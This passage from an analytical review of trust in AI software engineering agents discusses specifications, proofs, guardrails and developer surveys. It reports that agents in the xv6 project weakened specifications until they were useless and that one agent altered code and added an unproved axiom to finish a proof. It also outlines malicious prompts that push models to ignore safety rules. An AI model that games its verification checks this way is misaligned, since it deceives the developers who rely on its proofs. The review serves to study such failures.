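However, a failed proof is harder to interpret than a counterexample. The code or the invariant may be wrong, or the agent may have missed a proof that exists. LemmaNet left 61% of its obligations unproved, so a loop built on it would often return no clear answer. The testing agent is therefore still useful when a proving agent is available.

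The two kinds of check also fail differently. SpecRover's reviewer agent is itself a language model, and half of the patches it accepted were wrong. Rocq's kernel applies fixed rules, so the reliability of a proof's author does not matter. AutoRocq's 48 failed steps wasted some time but did no other harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not include the language model among the components a user has to trust.

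That list still includes Rocq, Frama-C and any model of the hardware, all of which can contain errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official description of the RISC-V processor that their proof relied on. The larger gap is at the start of Roychoudhury's loop, where a language model infers the intent and the kernel cannot detect a misreading.

### Wrong and weak specifications

A proof is only as good as its specification. Suppose the specification of the function above had only its first postcondition, that no element is greater than m. If the list holds 32-bit integers, this program satisfies it:

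```
largest(a):
    return 2147483647
```

That is the largest 32-bit integer, so no element can exceed it, and the proof would be valid even though the program is useless. The second postcondition, that m is an element of the list, rules this program out.

Experts can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also needed to require that every common element appear in the result.

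Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and a proof cannot show which the user wanted. Lahiri calls translating informal requests into checkable specifications "intent formalization". The result can be a few tests or a complete logical specification, depending on how much reliability the project needs.

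TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. The user then says whether a proposed output is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-generated code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method takes little effort from the user and focuses questions where a misreading is most likely.

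Lahiri also proposes two measures of a specification's quality. It is sound if it accepts the correct output of every known test, and complete if it rejects deliberately wrong outputs. For the list 3, 7, 2, the correct answer is 7. The weak specification accepts 7, so it is sound on this test. It rejects 3 but accepts 9, so it is incomplete. A check of this kind exposed the flaw that the experts had missed in the common-elements specification. The user may have the final say, but still needs tools that show what a specification allows.

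Agents can also change the specification to make a proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw agents weaken the specifications of functions, sometimes until the specifications were useless. One agent did not notice a bug in a function and could not prove the function correct, so it changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof.

Zhou and colleagues guard against this by comparing the theorem before and after the agent's work. They also reject new axioms and commands that skip part of a proof. Aria blocks similar shortcuts and checks that the agent has not dropped or altered any lemma. These checks work well when a person has written the right theorem, but they offer much less protection when an agent infers the specification, as in Roychoudhury's loop, because the first version may already be wrong.

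The xv6 project came close to such a failure. Its theorem about recovery after a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it did not cover recovering a user's files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

Their best defence was a short final theorem about what the user sees. People can concentrate on reading that theorem carefully. The thousands of specifications inside the proof need less scrutiny, because conflicts between them would make the theorem impossible to prove. This works well for a system whose visible behaviour is easy to describe, but many business applications can't be described so briefly.

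Roychoudhury now agrees that specifications are becoming the bottleneck. In *Skills for the future software profession*, which draws on two roundtables with researchers and practitioners, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) write that language models have largely automated the search for proofs, so the difficulty is shifting to finding the right specifications. They add that an inferred specification can stop matching the code as the code changes, so projects will need to keep checking that the two agree. The claim about proof search fits Aria and RAIN better than the results of Roychoudhury's own group, but the conclusion is sound, because faster proof search also makes it easier to prove the wrong statement.

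### Guardrails against insecure code

The four authors want guardrails, the paper's fourth source of trust, to protect against three threats:

- **Malicious prompts.** Someone writes instructions that persuade the model to ignore its safety rules and produce harmful or insecure code.
- **Malicious input code.** The request looks harmless, but the code supplied with it leads the model to produce something malicious.
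- **Vulnerable input code.** Nobody intends harm, but the existing code has a security flaw, and the model builds on it.

They suggest static checkers as one form of guardrail. These tools look for known kinds of fault, such as an out-of-bounds read, where a program reads memory beyond the end of a list. They can also follow data from an untrusted user to a sensitive operation such as a database query. This makes them well suited to the third threat, if they scan the surrounding code as well as the lines the agent changed.

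A static checker has much less information about what a particular project is meant to do. A website that lets any customer open any other customer's invoice may break no general rule, because only the project's own requirements call for the missing permission check. Malicious code can also consist of ordinary operations, such as sending files to an outside server, which might be a backup or a theft. A clean scan therefore means only that the code broke none of the checker's rules. The checker may also raise false alarms about safe code.

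Scanning the finished code also can't prevent a malicious prompt from making an agent delete files or send out data while it works. Limits on the agent's actions are a better defence. Aria, for instance, inspects each shell command before it runs and blocks those that delete files. The preprint argues for guardrails but gives no measurements to support them, so it doesn't show how many attacks they would stop.

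## How the work of software engineers would change

In early 2025 many programmers used tools that completed their code, but few companies had deployed fully automated AI software engineers. Roychoudhury and colleagues blamed this on developers' lack of trust. They expected tests, inferred specifications, proofs and guardrails to overcome it.

### Was distrust the barrier?

Their evidence for this premise is thin. They cite a January 2025 Forbes post by Lindsay Kohler, a behavioural scientist who writes about the future of work. They take it to show that trust is the key barrier to generative AI at work in general, although the blame in its headline falls on "a lack of vision". From this they infer that in programming the resistance comes from developers, not managers.

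Roychoudhury had better evidence from a survey done before language models, and he and Ray still showed a chart from it in June 2026. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), by Noller, Gao, Ridwan Shariffdeen and Roychoudhury, reports the survey, which asked 103 software practitioners about tools that repair programs automatically. It found that 72% were willing to review patches from these tools, but the same share would look at no more than five before losing trust or interest. Extra test cases would increase trust for 93% of respondents, and logical constraints would do so for 70%. The researchers concluded that full trust still required a person to review the patch.

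They also tested five repair tools under the conditions these developers wanted, with a one-hour limit and a correct patch among the first ten. Of 60 bugs, the tools that had to find the faulty line themselves each repaired at most two correctly. A tool that was given the location of the fix repaired eight, the best result. Developers in 2021 therefore had good reason to be wary. Agents in early 2025 were much better but still failed often, and the preprint does not separate distrust from the simpler explanation that the agents were not yet good enough.

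Later surveys also give reason to doubt that distrust is the main barrier to adoption, since many developers evidently adopted tools they did not trust. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the share of developers who used or planned to use AI rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

### From too little trust to too much

Agents then spread quickly. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 14% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in 2025, and 37% did in April 2026. By October, 66% of AI users worked in coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

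Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) also asked how far people trust AI output in their work, and 14,304 answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify it | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

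Stack Overflow's claim of a huge increase in favourable answers, from 31% in 2025 to a combined 87% a year later, is misleading because the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, and the 2025 question was about accuracy. As Our World in Data points out, respondents also choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of developers. But the answers suggest that most respondents attach conditions to their trust. Their use of AI fits this, since 67% used it to write code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, likewise reported in August that manual checks still controlled what reached production.

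Participants at two roundtables that Roychoudhury helped to organise in 2026 gave a less reassuring account. In *Skills for the future software profession*, he and his colleagues report the participants' observation that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with "limited scrutiny", which makes manual review an unreliable safeguard. This is compatible with the survey, because developers may sincerely say that they trust only what they can verify and still verify very little when thirty changes are waiting. Neither source measures how often that happens.

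There are good reasons to expect it, though. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, note that companies reward developers for finishing tasks, while bugs usually cause trouble later and for someone else, when the developer may already have left. They also describe "trust laundering", in which a developer who has little confidence in the AI accepts its code anyway because the team's tests and reviews should catch any problem. If the reviewer relies on tests written by the same agent that wrote the code, nobody has checked the code independently.

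### Does the thesis survive?

How engineers' work would change depends on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Aleti and colleagues stress that people may rely on a system that does not deserve it, or refuse to rely on one that does. The preprint's premise about adoption concerns developers' trust, while its tests and proofs mostly concern whether the system is trustworthy.

The premise has held up poorly, because developers adopted agents in large numbers without waiting for proofs or inferred specifications. But the need for evidence has grown, since a developer who barely reads a patch has little else to judge it by. The roundtable article makes the same point and predicts that specifications and checks that a machine can run will become the main basis for trust.

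The thesis no longer explains why anyone would supply the evidence. If distrust had kept agents out of companies, their makers would have had to provide evidence to sell them. Developers who accept code anyway put much less pressure on the makers, so the demand for evidence may have to come from employers, customers or regulators. According to the preprint, AI software engineers also need more quality assurance "until they become commonplace". They are now common, but familiarity with them has not made any particular patch more likely to be correct.

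Baltes and colleagues would want the field to use the word "trust" more carefully. They searched 2,670 software engineering papers from 2022 to 2024 and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Only three of those defined it, and only one used an established model of trust. That one was the program repair survey Roychoudhury co-wrote, so his record on this is better than most of his field's, although the preprint uses no such model.

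The model in that survey comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who studied how people rely on automation. In their model, trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too little trust leads people to leave a useful system unused, and too much leads them to misuse it. Calibrated trust is a better goal for Roychoudhury's programme than "greater trust", since good evidence should sometimes lead a developer to trust an agent less.

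Philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which matches how reliable the system really is. Baltes and colleagues give the example of someone who unknowingly relies on forged performance reports. That person's trust is justified but not well grounded. The same is true of a developer who relies on tests based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch. Programming with trust has to aim for both kinds of trust, so the independence of the checks matters as much as their number.

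### One agent or many?

In the preprint, Roychoudhury and colleagues also worry that separate agents for coding, testing, debugging and repair would become hard to maintain. They propose a single unified agent that a team can configure for each task, with human developers "vetting the results of the agent wherever needed". They expect newer models to absorb some of the abilities that agents add, which is another reason to aim for a more general agent.

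Roychoudhury's group built a first version, USEagent, which Applis, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unified Software Engineering agent as AI Software Engineer*. USEagent breaks AutoCodeRover's fixed two-stage workflow into separate actions, such as editing code or running tests, and adds a Meta-Agent that reads the task, picks an action and uses the result to decide what to do next. Given an incomplete patch, for example, it can run the tests, edit the code, test again and then stop. The Meta-Agent sets the goal of each action but leaves the details to the action. Applis and colleagues argue that people can follow these larger steps more easily than a long list of shell commands.

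To test it, they combined several existing benchmarks and added some tasks of their own:

| Kind of task | What the agent must do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program repair | Change a program to resolve an issue | 500 |
| Regression testing | Write a test for the change that an issue asks for | 298 |
| Code generation | Write a method from its documentation | 200 |
| Test generation | Write tests that cover all of a given method | 173 |
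| Partial fix | Resolve an issue, starting from a promising patch that failed | 100 |

USEagent succeeded on 33.3% of these 1,271 tasks, while OpenHands, a general agent that can run any shell command, succeeded on 26.8%. The repair tasks are the issues in SWE-bench Verified, where USEagent resolved 45.6% and the specialised AutoCodeRover 46.2%. The difference is three issues out of 500, so making the agent more general barely reduced its success at repair. USEagent's two percentages imply that it succeeded on only about a quarter of the other 771 tasks. The benchmark has a further 46 tasks that ask for a new feature together with its tests, which is closer to an engineer's ordinary work, but the total of 1,271 appears to exclude them.

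The forecast of a general agent has held up well. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot were the two agents developers chose most often in Stack Overflow's October results, and both handle many kinds of programming tasks. Later models did well with only a shell, which weakens USEagent's lead over OpenHands as evidence that an agent needs a prepared set of actions.

The 2026 roundtable article gives a seemingly opposite forecast, that engineers will manage "ecosystems of specialized agents" that write, review and verify one another's work. The two forecasts are compatible if a team configures one general agent for several roles. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so having one review another's work adds less assurance than their separate roles suggest.

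Chains of agents create another problem, which V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examine in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*. If a developer approves one agent's design and a second agent writes code from it, the developer may never look at the design again but still depends on every assumption in it. The paper borrows its title from Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on compilers, the programs that turn source code into a form a machine can run. Thompson showed that anyone who runs a program similarly relies on the tools that produced it.

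V and colleagues also argue that the evidence a team needs depends on how it uses the agent. If a developer reads a patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the project. If an agent commits the same patch without review, the team also needs to know how much damage a mistake would do and how easy the change would be to undo. They suggest that each agent pass on a short record of what it checked and what it could not.

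This extends Roychoudhury's account, which mostly considers one agent and one patch. V and colleagues also sort the trust factors from the magazine article into five properties of their own. They drop several factors, including performance, arguing that efficiency does not affect whether reliance is warranted. Roychoudhury's list is better here, since a correct program that responds too slowly can be useless in a car or a stock exchange. V and colleagues have not yet tested their conceptual framework on real projects.

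### What engineers would do instead

The roundtable article by Roychoudhury, Sungmin Kang and Baishakhi Ray gives the most detailed account of engineers' future work. The two roundtables took place in Singapore in January 2026 and in New York in June, with roughly 30 to 40 people at each. The article names three tasks for future engineers.

**Judging specifications.** Agents will draft most specifications, and engineers will decide whether they capture what people want. The authors don't think engineers need to become experts in formal methods, but they will need to reason about conflicts between tests, specifications and code. In the triangle program, for example, the sentence "isosceles triangles have two equal sides" is also true of a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 2, but the expected output in a test is "equilateral". Someone who knows what the program is for has to decide which is right.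 In finance or healthcare, that decision requires knowledge of the field, so the authors recommend combining computing degrees with other subjects.

**Designing agent workflows.** Engineers will decide which parts of an organisation's work to hand to agents, and set rules that the agents cannot evade. Participants described companies that automated one step of a process without considering the effect on the rest. They also discussed the long-term upkeep of the instruction files that describe to agents how a project works, since these files become a record of the project's intent. In their slides, Ray and Roychoudhury mention "forward deployment" engineers, who would examine a whole process to work out what to automate and at what risk.

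**Managing cognitive debt.** Technical debt refers to shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is the understanding of a system that its developers lose as agents write and maintain more of it. The code may work even though nobody remembers why it was designed that way or which business rules it must never break, and this becomes a problem when someone has to change or audit it. Developers used to gain this understanding by writing the code, and they gain much less of it by reviewing an agent's summary.

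The authors suggest that teams store specifications, prompts, tool policies and records of agents' actions alongside the code. This would preserve information that teams now often lose. But the records help only if someone reads them, as the partly unread design document in the xv6 project showed. In their slides, Ray and Roychoudhury list cognitive debt among the topics that are hard to cover and leave open which tools and processes would reduce it.

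According to the article, human programmers "will be liable" for correctness, maintainability, security and compliance even when an agent writes both the code and the tests. The article cites no law or contract for this, so the claim is best read as a rule the authors think projects should adopt. Baltes and colleagues see confusion about who is responsible, and the rule gives a clear answer. Without it, a fault might be attributed to the developer who used the agent, the reviewer who approved the change or the team whose tests missed it. But the rule fits badly with the article's other observations, because it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for code they have neither the time to read nor the background to understand, unless their employer gives them good evidence and the authority to reject a change.

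These meetings can show what experienced people have noticed and what their organisations are trying, but not how common any of it is, and the article gives no counts or votes. The guest list was also selective. National University of Singapore's *AI for Code Industry Roundtable* (2026) lists 32 confirmed attendees for the first meeting, mostly professors, senior scientists and executives. Three worked for Sonar, and two others had co-founded AutoCodeRover with members of Roychoudhury's group. The participants' view that verification was becoming more important is unsurprising, since the event's theme was "Using AI for Code with Trust". The remark about limited scrutiny is more informative because it describes behaviour the organisers would not have wanted to find.

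### How much people still need to check

The preprint says that people will vet results "wherever needed", but does not specify where. Strong models now resolve nearly all the issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had checked for clarity. For such work, a person can often rely on good tests.

When the task is to choose a design or work out what a customer meant, no existing test defines a good result, so a person still needs to examine the work itself. A change that a team could not easily undo also deserves human review, even if it passes every test.

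Since nobody can read everything, Aleti and colleagues propose that developers inspect selected evidence about a change, including the agent's main decisions, assumptions and uncertainties. Agents would also keep monitoring the code after release, so that the team treats it as provisional. This is a practical extension of Roychoudhury's programme, but how well it works depends on who selects the evidence. An agent that has misunderstood a task may leave out the assumption a person would have questioned. Developers therefore need the test results and proof checks directly from the tools that produced them, as well as the agent's summary.
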